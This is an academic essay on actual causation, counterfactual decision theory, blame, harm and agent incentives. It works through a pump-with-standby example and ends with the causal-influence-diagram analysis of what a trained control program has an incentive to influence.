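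The rule that scores acts by what they cause gives the same answer if we use the but-for test to decide what counts as a cause. Starting the main pump passes the test only if the standby isn't ready, so it scores 10(1 − r), minus 1 for electricity. Leaving it off never passes, so it scores 0. Starting is therefore better when r is below 0.9. Céspedes finds the same kind of agreement in cases without costs, though he points out that the two theories agree for different reasons. On the usual theory, both acts are good because the bottle will break either way, whereas on the causal rule, both score nothing because neither makes a difference.

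He is less satisfied with Hitchcock's contrast between a retrospective notion of causation and a prospective one. He says the contrast explains little, because anyone deliberating has to assume that the acts in question have not happened yet. It also relies on the order of events in time, which the counterfactual theory was supposed to do without. He is right that tense isn't the important difference. The controller can ask in advance, "Would I be the one who filled the tank?", which is a question about actual causation. An accountant can ask the next morning whether starting the main pump was worth the money, which is a question about dependence. But the main part of Hitchcock's answer still holds, since the accountant has no use for actual causation.

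### Is the disagreement about a name?

Brian Hedden (2023) goes further and argues that counterfactual decision theory, on which an agent should choose the act that would have the best results, differs from causal decision theory "properly so-called" and is better than it.

In Hedden's first example, you want a window broken and don't care how. Someone has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw too, your rock will knock the other one aside and break the window, but you will have wasted some energy. Hedden calls this overdetermination, though we have been calling it preemption. You obviously shouldn't throw. Hedden acknowledges that every existing version of causal decision theory gives this verdict, but he objects that they do so only by departing from the theory's guiding idea, that acts should be judged by how likely they are to cause good results.

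Gallow replies that the theory's founders were guided by a different idea, that an agent should care about what it can influence and ignore what it can't. You can't influence whether the window breaks, so you have no reason to throw, even though your throw would cause it to break. In Gallow's view, actual causation matters for responsibility rather than for choice, so if you threw, you would owe the owner a new window.

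Gallow supports this reading from the founders' texts. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Howard Sobel and James Joyce all stated their theories in terms of counterfactuals, and Brian Skyrms accepted a counterfactual version of his. Gallow admits that some of them were careless. Lewis opens his 1981 paper with acts that "tend to cause good results", which sounds like the thought Hedden criticises. But the founders wrote much more often of influence and control. They also had a reason to prefer the word "causal", because they wanted to include colleagues who analysed influence in some other way.

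Hedden's case for a real difference also relies on an example with two bets. Let Q be the proposition that the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together entail that you take bet A. Bet A wins $1 if Q is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet B wins $10 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic. According to Hedden, causal decision theory must recommend B, because you control neither the laws nor the distant past, and B pays more whether Q is true or false. His own theory recommends A, because you will almost certainly win if you take it.

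Gallow points out that you can't win by taking B, because Q is about your own choice and is false if you take B. So B is not better in both cases, and the argument that causal decision theory gives that advice fails. He then applies Lewis's theory with Lewis's small miracles. If you think you will take B, you should also think that A would have lost you $10, because choosing A would have taken a miracle. The theory then recommends A only if you are more than 9/11 confident that you will choose A. This odd advice comes from the miracles, and Hedden's theory would give the same advice if it used the same counterfactuals.

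Most of the dispute therefore seems to be verbal. Hedden prefers Stalnaker's formula, but says his only objection to Joyce's version is "terminological". He has one substantive disagreement with Lewis and Skyrms, about bets like the one on the coin. When there is no fact about what the result would be, Hedden doubts that there is always a fact about what the chances would be. Joyce has the same worry, and asks how likely it is that a child you never had would have become a dentist. This disagreement doesn't affect the pumps case, where everyone in the debate would do the same calculation.

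The popular slogan still matters, because someone who took it literally would pay for the main pump at r = 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory credits Hedden, following Hitchcock, with showing that the slogan isn't quite accurate. One can accept that correction without renaming the theory.

### Choosing as an intervention

The calculation is also easy to state with interventions. We replace the counterfactuals with the probability of each outcome when the agent sets the act:

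U(a) = sum over outcomes y of P(Y = y given do(A = a)) × V(a, y)

Under do(A = 1), the main pump runs and the tank fills with probability 1. Under do(A = 0), the main pump stays off, so the equation K = R and not H becomes K = R, and the tank fills if the standby is ready, which has probability r. The two acts are therefore again worth 9 and 10r. Each value of R corresponds to one column of the table, so this calculation is Lewis's sum in different notation.

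Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the debate about Newcomb's problem depends on the difference between learning that an event happened and acting to bring it about. Suppose the standby pump is ready on eight nights in ten, and the previous controller always checked it and left the main pump off only if it was ready. The logbook then shows a full tank on every night when the main pump was off, so P(Y = 1 given A = 0) is 1. A new controller who relies on that figure without checking the standby will calculate an expected value of 10 for leaving the main pump off. The true expected value is 8, because do(A = 0) breaks the connection between the standby's condition and the decision.

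An evidential decision theorist can answer that the new controller knows that nobody has checked and should take this into account. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls this the standard strategy of sophisticated evidential theories, which in effect hold fixed whatever produces a misleading correlation. He argues that the strategy fails in some ordinary cases where the best act won't influence the desired outcome. He objects that evidential theory can't represent the reasoning that leads people to such acts, even if it can be made to recommend them.

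In the formula, the standby responds to the decision. If we instead hold the standby off under both options, as we did to show that the decision was an actual cause, the tank stays empty whenever the main pump is off. The acts are then worth 9 and 0, the same scores that Céspedes's rule gave them. Holding the standby off is a legitimate way to find out what the main pump contributed, but the rule goes wrong by scoring the acts this way, because keeping both pumps off isn't one of the controller's options.

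Interventions and counterfactuals also agree more generally. Sobel and Joyce use imaging, which moves the probability of each world where the agent doesn't perform an act to the nearest worlds where the agent does. Huber proves in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that in any causal model without loops, the probabilities after an intervention are imaging probabilities. For the controller, if the standby is ready and the main pump is on, the nearest world with the main pump off also has the standby ready, so imaging gives r again.

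It is less clear that interventions improve on the older formulas. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, raises three problems for the interventionist version and suggests that solving them leads back to roughly what Lewis and Skyrms proposed. According to *Decision and foreknowledge*, the theories that Hitchcock and Reuben Stern base on interventions differ from orthodox causal decision theory only when future events have caused the agent's knowledge of them. A controller with an ordinary logbook has no such knowledge.

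### Wanting to have done it oneself

So far, the controller's choices have depended only on the tank and the cost of electricity. Some agents also care about their own part in an outcome. A climber may reasonably walk up a mountain even though a cable car would take her to the same summit.

Hedden argues that causal decision theory can't handle values of this kind. In his example, you can go for a walk before dinner or sit at home. You would like to walk, and you would like cake rather than jelly for dessert, but dessert is already made. Going for a walk doesn't *cause* you to go for a walk, so he suggests that a theory based on effects would leave out the pleasure of walking.

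Gallow answers that the formulas assign values to acts together with states, so they already include the act. Suppose walking and cake are each worth 2, and cake and jelly are equally likely. Walking is worth 4 with cake and 2 with jelly, for an average of 3. Sitting at home averages 1, so the theory recommends the walk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry states the general requirement that outcomes include every relevant consideration. For example, if someone dislikes risk, the outcomes of a risky act must include the risk itself.

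The same method works for a controller who wants to be the one who fills the tank. We divide "full tank" into two outcomes, one where the controller filled it and one where the standby did, and give the first an extra value b. Starting the main pump is now worth 9 + b, and leaving it off is still worth 10r, so the controller should start the pump if r is below 0.9 + b/10. If b is 0.6, the threshold is 0.96, so at r = 0.95 the controller should start the main pump, because starting it is worth 9.6 and leaving it off is worth 9.5. If b is 2, the controller should start it even at r = 1.

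The rule hasn't changed, because whether the controller fills the tank depends on the decision. If the controller had left the pump off, the tank would still have been full, but the standby would have filled it. Céspedes's rule is a special case that suits an agent who values a full tank at 10 if the agent filled it and at nothing if the standby did. Some agents may have those values, but most people who want water don't.

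A structural model can also represent this preference. *Subjective Causality* (2024) shows that if an agent's preferences among interventions satisfy certain axioms, we can describe the agent as maximising expected utility in a causal model. Utility in that model depends on the values of all the variables, so we can add the bonus b when the main pump runs and the tank fills. The model therefore has to include the pumps. With only A, R and Y, we could add b when the controller starts the main pump and the tank is full. That gives the right result tonight, but it would also reward a controller whose main pump broke down while the standby filled the tank.

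Actual causation therefore still affects the decision through what the agent values, and so do the disputes about how to define it. If both pumps run because of the miswiring, the controller is only part of a cause under Halpern's definition and has to decide whether that is enough to earn the bonus. Someone who cares only about whether the water came through the main pump can avoid the question.

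Adding value for having done something oneself doesn't justify every choice, because the bonus has to be consistent from one decision to the next. A controller with b at 0.6 should rely on the standby when r is 0.97, and should not start the main pump at r = 1 if that costs more than 0.6. Someone who always starts it, whatever the cost, must have some other preference or be making a mistake. The bonus also depends on whose preference it represents. If the town pays for the electricity and only wants water, its b is zero, and at r = 0.95 it would want the controller to leave the main pump off.

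## Who is to blame, and who did harm, if the outcome would have come anyway?

Suppose that on another night the tank has a crack near the top, and filling it floods the cellar next door. The controller knows about the crack and starts the main pump anyway. The standby is ready, so the cellar would flood even if the controller left the main pump off. If the controller knows this when choosing, the flood is no reason to prefer either option, because it happens under both. But the neighbour wants to know who flooded the cellar and who should pay, and the fact that it would have flooded anyway doesn't obviously settle either question.

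Judging a past decision differs from making one partly because we now know the outcome. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) discusses a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. A cold costs $300, so when Joe decides whether to spray, the expected cost to Glenn is 0.1 × $300 = $30. Legally, Glenn can't sue until he has suffered some damage. Of every 100 people in his position, 30 would catch a cold after spraying, and 20 of those would have caught it anyway. Once Glenn has a cold, the chance that the spraying made the difference is therefore one in three, and the damage comes to $100. The two figures agree on average, since a 30 per cent chance of paying $100 is worth $30, but a court deciding what to award Glenn once he is ill needs the second.

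This calculation still depends on what would have happened otherwise, so the neighbour gets nothing if the standby was certain to run. To explain why the neighbour might have a claim, we need a reason to care about who actually caused the flood.

### An intervener who never has to act

Harry Frankfurt published the best-known case of this kind in 1969, as an objection to the principle that people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided. In his version, a neuroscientist stands ready to take control of Jones's brain. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses another version, in which Black wants Jones to kill Smith and waits to see whether Jones will poison Smith's drink. If Jones doesn't, Black will give him a loaded gun and persuade him to shoot Smith. Jones, who is unsure what Black intends,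 poisons the drink of his own accord, and Smith dies without Black intervening.

Jones seems responsible for Smith's death, because Black's plan had no effect on what Jones did. Yet Jones could not have avoided being a cause of the death, since he would have shot Smith if he had not poisoned him. A defender of the principle can reply that Jones could have avoided *poisoning* Smith, and that we blame him for that. This reply saves the principle by changing what Jones is responsible for, and Smith's family may still want to hold him responsible for the death.

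This case has the same equations as the pump example with a standby that is always ready. The poisoning takes the place of the controller's decision, and Black's persuasion takes the place of the standby. The poisoning is therefore an actual cause of the death by Halpern's 2015 definition, just as the controller's decision is an actual cause of the flood.

Being a cause is not enough for blame, because a doctor can cause a death that nobody could have foreseen. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think that judgements of moral responsibility depend on causation, on how blameworthy the agent was given the likely results of the available acts, and on whether the agent intended the outcome. They leave open how to combine the three.

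### Two fires and one forest

The law also has to deal with symmetric overdetermination. Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn the forest down. Neither passes the but-for test, so a court that relied on that test alone would find that the arsonist did not cause the fire. If a second arsonist had taken the place of the lightning, each could avoid liability by arguing that the other's match would have burned the forest anyway.

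The NESS test was meant for such cases. It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The dropped match was enough by itself to burn the forest, and removing it leaves that set empty, so the match is a cause. The same is true of the lightning. Halpern's review, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), describes the test as perhaps the best worked-out approach in the legal literature, but much less secure in cases of preemption.

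In one case, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can take effect. The poisoning and the drinking together still look sufficient for Pamela's death, and the drinking alone does not, so Claire seems to have caused it. Richard Wright answers that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern agrees that this matters but doesn't see how to use it in the test. The poisoning and the drinking are sufficient without that condition, because Pamela dies whether or not she is still alive when the poison takes effect. The test needs a definition of "sufficient", and he expects any definition to require something like structural equations.

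As with the two rocks, a structural model needs a variable that distinguishes the two possible killers, and courts look for the same kind of evidence. If A's bullet would have entered the victim from the left and B's from the right, the wound shows which of them killed him. The flow meter on the main pump could provide such evidence in the neighbour's claim.

### Degrees of responsibility

Actual causation is all or nothing, so it treats a voter in a landslide like a voter in a close election. Chockler and Halpern wanted to distinguish them. They give an act that is not a cause a degree of responsibility of 0, and an act that is a cause the following degree:

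Degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the least number of changes to other variables that would make the outcome depend on the act. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. But if five voters had voted the other way, the score would have been 6–5, and any of the remaining six could have reversed the result by switching. So k is 5 for each voter, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the actual score is 6–5, k is 0 for each of the six winning voters, and each has a degree of 1.

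Chockler and Halpern use the original definition of causation. Under the 2015 definition, the variables in a witness keep their actual values, so k would always be 0. But any six of the 11 votes are then a joint cause of the victory, because switching all six reverses the result and switching only five does not. Each voter therefore supplies one-sixth of a joint cause, which is the same fraction as before.

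If both pumps run because of the miswiring, the flood depends on one pump only if we switch off the other. That is one change, so the controller's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Tonight's correctly wired pumps allow two answers. If we may hold the standby idle, as it actually was, nothing has to change and the degree is 1. If we may not, because a ready standby would have started, we have to suppose that it was out of order, which is one change and makes the degree 1/2. Chockler and Halpern find the same two answers for Suzy's rock. With 20 ready standbys, the answers would be 1 and 1/21.

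Treating those 20 standbys as a single variable, "the state of the standbys", would raise the second answer from 1/21 to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern point out the same problem in the landslide, where combining ten of the voters into one variable raises the eleventh's responsibility from 1/6 to 1/2. They suggest correcting for this by weighting the variables, but someone then has to choose the weights.

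The degrees are also not shares of a fixed total, since they add up to 6 in the close election and to 11/6 in the landslide. A lone voter who decides a 1–0 election gets the same degree as each of the 100 voters on the winning side of a 100–99 election, although the 100 might reasonably feel that they share the responsibility. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

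Degree of responsibility is a poor guide to dividing damages. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same instant, so that Suzy and Billy each have a degree of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern explain that in American tort law, another wrongdoer's part in an injury doesn't generally reduce a defendant's own responsibility. If Billy has no money, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy, not just $50. Chockler and Halpern also suspect that courts would hold Billy partly responsible if his rock arrived too late, although his degree of responsibility would then be 0.

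The measure has more support as a description of how people judge. Halpern's review cites experiments in which people seem to use something like it, although later work suggests that they also consider how many ways there are to make an act critical. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) based their model of people's intuitive judgements on Chockler and Halpern's measure. They also stress that judging someone causally responsible does not automatically mean blaming them.

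### What the agent expected

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the agent's expected degree of responsibility across the situations the agent considers possible before acting. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who fires the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

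Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness drops actual causation and compares the available acts. For an act a and an alternative a′, they first calculate how much likelier a makes the outcome:

δ = P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′), or 0 if this is negative

They then reduce δ if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

Blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × (N − extra cost of a′)/N

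N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and the larger N is, the less costs count as an excuse. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest of the values calculated for each alternative.

The standby is again ready with probability r. Starting the main pump makes the flood certain, and leaving it off gives a flood with probability r. Leaving it off puts no extra burden on the controller, so the controller's blameworthiness is 1 − r, which is also the decision's expected effect on the tank. The table compares blameworthiness with the expected degree of responsibility.

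| Measure | r = 0 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected responsibility, if we may hold a ready standby idle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected responsibility, if we may not | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

If leaving the pump off meant a night of carrying water by hand, at an extra cost of 5, the figure of 0.2 would fall to 0.1 with N at 10, but only to 0.19 with N at 100. Costs have to matter somehow, because we don't usually blame a man for failing to save someone if he would have died doing it.

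The difficulty is in the last column, where Jones's blameworthiness for Smith's death is 0 if he is certain that Black would succeed, even though he caused the death and intended it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable. They compare Jones to a man who votes for a candidate whom the army would install anyway, and add that nobody could really be certain of the army's success. The result is easier to accept for the voter than for the murderer, because voting for the wrong candidate isn't a crime. A killer could also reduce his blameworthiness by making sure that an accomplice was ready to kill the victim if he failed, though it seems this should increase it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can answer that causation and intention still count against Jones, and they admit that others might call their measure "responsibility" instead. But then blameworthiness in their sense measures expected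 influence, and most of what people hold against Jones is that he caused the death and intended it.

A blameworthiness of 0 also depends on which acts were available. If the controller could have left the main pump off and disconnected the standby, doing both would certainly have kept the cellar dry. The controller's blameworthiness is then 1 even when r is 1, less any allowance for the trouble of disconnecting the standby. Similarly, if Jones knew of Black's plan and could have warned Smith, his blameworthiness for the death would no longer be 0.

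Blameworthiness also depends on which probabilities we use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't want to excuse a doctor who thinks a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings, so they allow us to use the probabilities he *should* have had. When there is a backup, this standard can lower a negligent agent's blameworthiness. A controller who has never heard of the standby, and so puts r at 0, has a blameworthiness of 1 by those probabilities. If the controller should have read the manual and known that the standby was certain to run, blameworthiness under this standard is 0.

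### Groups in which no one act matters

The same formula can assign little blame to every member of a group. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, fish stocks collapse because too many fishermen fail to limit their catch. A fisherman who has good reason to think that nearly all the others will overfish can expect his own restraint to make almost no difference, so his blameworthiness is close to 0. If all the fishermen reason this way, the stocks collapse and none of them is much to blame.

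Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this disconcerting and suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent. The group could have limited its fishing, so its blameworthiness is close to 1. They propose dividing the group's blame among its members using Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, but say that this needs more research. If two controllers at separate stations each start a pump that would flood the cellar, and each is certain that the other will do so, each has an individual blameworthiness of 0. The pair has a blameworthiness of 1, and if their degrees of responsibility are equal, it would be natural to assign half to each.

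Treating a group as one agent is more convincing if its members can coordinate. Fishermen in one village can meet and agree on a limit, but two controllers who have never been in contact can't choose a joint act. Treating the controllers as one agent blames them for not taking an option that neither had.

### When one agent acts after another

Further problems arise if the agents act in turn, because a later agent may respond to an earlier one. Halpern's review uses a story of Ned Hall's about two doctors. Monday's doctor gives Billy a dose of medicine that cures him, so Tuesday's doctor gives him nothing. A second dose would have killed him, and if Monday's doctor had forgotten the first, Tuesday's doctor would have given it. Tuesday's restraint is a cause of Billy being alive on Wednesday, and Monday's treatment is a cause of that restraint. But Monday's treatment is not a cause of Billy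 being alive, because he would have lived without it. Credit for the later doctor's decision therefore doesn't pass back to the earlier one. (Monday's doctor can still take credit for an earlier recovery.)

The law sometimes cuts off responsibility in such sequences even if the outcome depends on the first act. If Anne carelessly spills petrol and Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, Anne is legally a cause of the fire. She isn't if Bob drops the cigarette maliciously, although the fire depends on her spill in both cases. Halpern explains the difference by ranking how normal events are, with a malicious intervention ranked as less normal than a careless one.

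Failures to act create the opposite problem, of too much responsibility. Suppose any of a hospital's 100 doctors could have treated Billy, but none did. His illness depends on each doctor's failure, so if the model includes them all, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Here too, Halpern uses normality to single out the doctor assigned to Billy, because doctors don't normally treat other doctors' patients. So to divide responsibility for a sequence of decisions by several agents, we need to know what each agent was supposed to do as well as the equations.

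### Whether the act did harm

The neighbour might care more about whether the controller did harm than about blame. On the most widely discussed account, an act harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. This is a but-for test, so it also fails when a backup would have produced the same outcome. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The heart attack seems to have harmed him, although he would have died anyway. Bradley concluded that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it.

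Two formal accounts from 2022 try to rescue it with causal models. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes the first, by Richens, Beard and Thompson, as comparing what the agent did with a default action. Suppose a dry cellar is worth 1 to the neighbour and a flooded one 0, and the default is leaving the main pump off. The cellar floods either way, so the simple version of the account implies no harm. Richens and colleagues therefore add a version that follows an act's effects along chosen paths only. If we choose the path through the main pump and keep the standby in its actual state, we compare a flooded cellar with a dry one, and the controller did harm.

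Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default *utility*, a level of well-being to which we compare the outcome. An act harms someone if it meets the first two conditions below, and strictly harms them if it also meets the third:

- **H1:** The outcome is worse for the person than the default.
- **H2:** The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
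- **H3:** The alternative would not in fact have led to an outcome that was even worse.

In H2, "caused" follows Halpern's 2015 definition. If the default is a dry cellar, the flood meets H1. It meets H2 because, with the standby held idle, leaving the main pump off would have kept the cellar dry. It meets H3 because leaving the pump off would in fact have led to the same flood, not a worse one. The controller therefore strictly harmed the neighbour, and by the same reasoning the heart attack harmed Batman.

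H1 separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping a set of golf clubs that he might have given away to Robin, because Robin had no reason to expect them. A customer who leaves no tip may harm a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects tips.

H3 matters when the backup would have been worse. In another of their examples, a self-driving car injures its driver, Bob, by steering into the safety fence to avoid a stationary car. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and injured him more severely. If the default is that Bob is uninjured, steering into the fence harmed him but did not strictly harm him, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes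 that option, the car strictly harmed him. Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options to include, and the definition doesn't settle that dispute.

One of Beckers and colleagues' two main criticisms of the account by Richens and colleagues is that, under it, an agent who performs the default action never counts as causing harm. A doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction has clearly harmed the patient, but if following the guidelines is the default, there is no other action to compare the prescription with. Richens and colleagues could choose another default, such as prescribing nothing, but they mention guidelines as an example of a default.

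The second criticism is that they don't explain how to choose the paths, which gives a modeler too much freedom to produce a desired verdict. H2 does differ here, because it doesn't require the modeler to pick a path. Any witness will do, as long as its variables keep their actual values. But Beckers and colleagues let the modeler choose the default utility and the range of options, and they regard the freedom to choose the default utility as a feature of their definition.

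Their definition also gives the same result as the 2015 definition for switches. If someone turns a valve that only determines whether water floods the cellar through the left or the right drain, turning it counts as strictly harming the neighbour.

One of Beckers and colleagues' own examples gives a more troubling result. A parent must choose which of two children will live, and the other will die. If the parent chooses the first, and we hold fixed that the first child lives while switching the choice to the second, both live. The choice therefore counts as strict harm, although one child would have died whichever the parent chose. Beckers and colleagues present this as a difference from the but-for account, but it is hard to see as an improvement. A normality ranking might rule out the contingency in which both children live, but it could also rule out the one that the neighbour's claim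 against the controller depends on.

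## Does an agent have an incentive to control what a backup already secures?

Blame and harm concern acts already performed, but a designer can ask, before training a program to run the pumps, what the program would gain by influencing. The designer wants it to gain from a full tank. If it would also gain from influencing the standby pump, the designer may want to change the reward first. But if the standby would fill the tank anyway, it isn't obvious that the program has anything to gain from controlling the tank.

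In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define several kinds of incentive that can be derived from a causal model. They assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, so their results describe the behaviour a reward favours, which a badly trained program might not learn.

### A causal model that includes a decision

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with marked nodes for an agent's decision and its utility. An arrow from a variable into the decision means that the agent observes that variable before deciding. A structural causal influence model adds an equation for every variable except the decision, along with probabilities for whatever the equations leave out. The agent supplies the missing equation, called its policy, a rule for choosing an act given what it observes. Adding the policy gives an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions work as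 before. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses these diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

For the pumps, we keep the equations H = A, K = R and not H, and Y = H or K. A is now the decision, and the utility is:

U = 10Y − A

These values are the same as before. We can now read r, the probability that the standby is ready, as the share of training nights on which it is ready. The controller observes nothing before deciding. The graph has the same arrows as before, plus Y → U for the value of the water and A → U for the electricity.

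These arrows have to represent causes, because a diagram that merely fits the data can give the wrong incentives. The main pump always does what the controller decides, so we could redraw the diagram with arrows from A straight to K and Y and none leaving H. The redrawn diagram would predict the same frequencies under every policy, but it would imply that jamming the main pump has no effect on the tank. Everitt and colleagues give an example of a diagram with the same flaw. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, makes the related claim that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model.

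### What the agent would like to control and what it can control

A variable has positive value of control if the agent could get a higher expected utility by choosing that variable's equation as well as its own policy. When r is 0.8, the controller's best choice is to start the main pump, which gives an expected utility of 9. If it could also choose the equation for R, the standby's readiness, it would make the standby always ready, leave the main pump off and get 10, so control of R is worth 1.

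*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) called positive value of control an intervention incentive. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, replaced this definition because it included events that the agent has no way to bring about. Under the old definition, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent resigning immediately, even if none of its moves could make that happen. The controller likewise has an intervention incentive on the standby's readiness, but nothing it does affects that readiness, so the incentive can't help predict what it will do.

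The replacement, which the 2021 paper calls an instrumental control incentive, takes account of what the decision can affect. To test for one on a variable X:

1. Take an optimal policy and calculate its expected utility.
2. Choose an alternative decision d and work out what value X would have had under do(A = d).
3. Give X that value, but leave the decision itself as it was. Variables downstream of X respond to the change, and everything else stays the same.
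4. Calculate the expected utility again.

There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, the two figures differ:

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Here X_d is the value X would have had under the alternative decision, and U(X_d) is the utility when X has that value. U(X_d) is a nested counterfactual because it uses what X would have been to determine what the utility would have been. Judea Pearl calls the difference a natural indirect effect, meaning the part of the decision's effect that passes through X. If the agent observes anything before deciding, both expectations are conditional on what it observed.

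The formula in the 2021 paper doesn't specify which alternative decision to use. Carey and colleagues require only that some alternative makes a difference, and so do Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. In the case of the pumps, the controller has only one alternative, so there is no need to specify which one to use.

### The incentives when the standby is more or less reliable

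Suppose r is 0.8 again, so the optimal policy is to start the main pump, with an expected utility of 9. If the controller had left it off, the tank would have been full only on the nights when the standby was ready. If we give Y the value it would have had with the main pump off, but still subtract 1 for starting the pump, the expected utility is 10 × 0.8 − 1 = 7. This differs from 9, so there is an instrumental control incentive on Y.

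The same calculation for each variable gives:

| | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal decision | Start main pump | Leave it off | Leave it off |
| Expected utility | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| With Y as it would be under the other decision | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| With H as it would be under the other decision | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| With K as it would be under the other decision | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Incentive on | Y and H | Y, H and K | K only |

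When the standby is certain to be ready (r = 1), the controller has no incentive to control whether the tank fills. More generally, changing Y in this way changes the expected utility by 10(1 − r), which is the decision's expected effect on the tank multiplied by the value of a full tank. The change is 2 at r = 0.8 and 0.5 at r = 0.95. For the outcome, the definition therefore follows counterfactual dependence. At r = 1, a controller who started the main pump would be an actual cause of the full tank but would still have no incentive to control whether it fills.

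At r = 0.95, the agent has an incentive to control Y even though the optimal policy leaves the main pump off. The test ignores the cost of electricity because that cost links the decision to the utility directly, not through the tank. An incentive in this sense is a reason that other reasons may outweigh, and it does not show that the agent intends to fill the tank or acts to fill it.

The figures for H match those for Y because the standby responds to the main pump. At r = 0.8, if we switch off the main pump without changing the decision, the standby takes over whenever it is ready. Under the other wiring, where the decision locks off the standby, switching off the main pump leaves the tank empty and the expected utility falls to −1. The incentive on Y is unchanged because it depends only on what each decision would lead to.

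Suppose the controller also gets the bonus of 2 for filling the tank itself. At r = 1 it then starts the main pump, which is worth 11. Giving Y or K its value under the other decision changes nothing. But if we switch the main pump off, the standby fills the tank and the controller loses the bonus, which leaves 9. Of these three variables, the controller has an incentive to control only H, so the test distinguishes wanting to fill the tank oneself from wanting it full.

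### An incentive on the standby but not on the tank

More strangely, at r = 1 there is an incentive on K, whether the standby runs, but none on whether the tank fills, even though the standby's only use is to fill the tank. The optimal policy leaves the main pump off, and the standby fills the tank. If the controller had started the main pump, the standby would have stayed off, so we set K to 0. The main pump also stays off, because the decision hasn't changed and H isn't downstream of K. The tank is therefore empty, and the utility falls from 10 to 0.

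Halpern's test and the incentive test both use the same impossible situation, in which the standby is ready but both pumps are idle. Halpern's test reaches it by reversing the decision and holding the standby at its actual value, while the incentive test keeps the decision and gives the standby the value it would have had under the opposite decision.

Leaving the main pump off at r = 1 is not an actual cause of the full tank under Halpern's 2015 definition, so the tests can disagree. The incentive on K looks more like one of Lewis's chains of dependence. The standby's running depends on the controller leaving the main pump off, and the tank's filling depends on the standby's running, but the filling doesn't depend on the controller's decision.

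The incentive test avoids one odd result of Lewis's chains. Even if the dog that bit the bomber had wanted an explosion, it would have had no instrumental control incentive on which hand he used, because his right hand would also have set off the bomb. In Lewis's chain, the explosion depends on the man's using his left hand because he might otherwise not have pushed the button at all. The incentive test instead compares his left hand with the hand he would have used if the dog had not bitten him, which is his right.

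Everitt and colleagues describe the instrumental control incentive as a refinement of value of control, limited to variables the agent can influence. This is true of their graphical criteria, but not of every set of equations. At r = 1, control of the standby has no value because the controller already gets the maximum of 10, yet there is an instrumental control incentive on it. Carey and colleagues' description fits better. They say that the agent either could benefit from controlling the variable or would lose utility if it lost that control.

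Even so, the size of the change is a poor guide to how much the controller stands to gain or lose by its decision. At r = 1, the controller can choose only between 10 and 9. If electricity were free, both decisions would be optimal. There would then be no incentive on K, because the definition requires a difference under every optimal policy, and the standby makes none under the policy that starts the main pump. Charging a penny for electricity would make leaving the pump off the only optimal policy, which would create an incentive on K with a difference of 10.

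The missing incentive on H also doesn't imply that the controller is equally likely to run the main pump or leave it off. When the standby is always ready, it runs exactly when the main pump doesn't, so keeping the standby running means keeping the main pump off. Carey and colleagues warn that a designer can conclude little from the absence of an incentive on one variable if another variable acts as a proxy for it, because an incentive on the proxy can lead to the same decisions.

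### What the graph can rule out

A designer often knows which variables affect which others but not the exact equations. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a path of arrows from the decision through X to a utility. In the pump graph, H, K and Y all lie on such paths. No arrow leads to R, the standby's readiness, so the controller can't have an instrumental control incentive on it, whatever the equations are.

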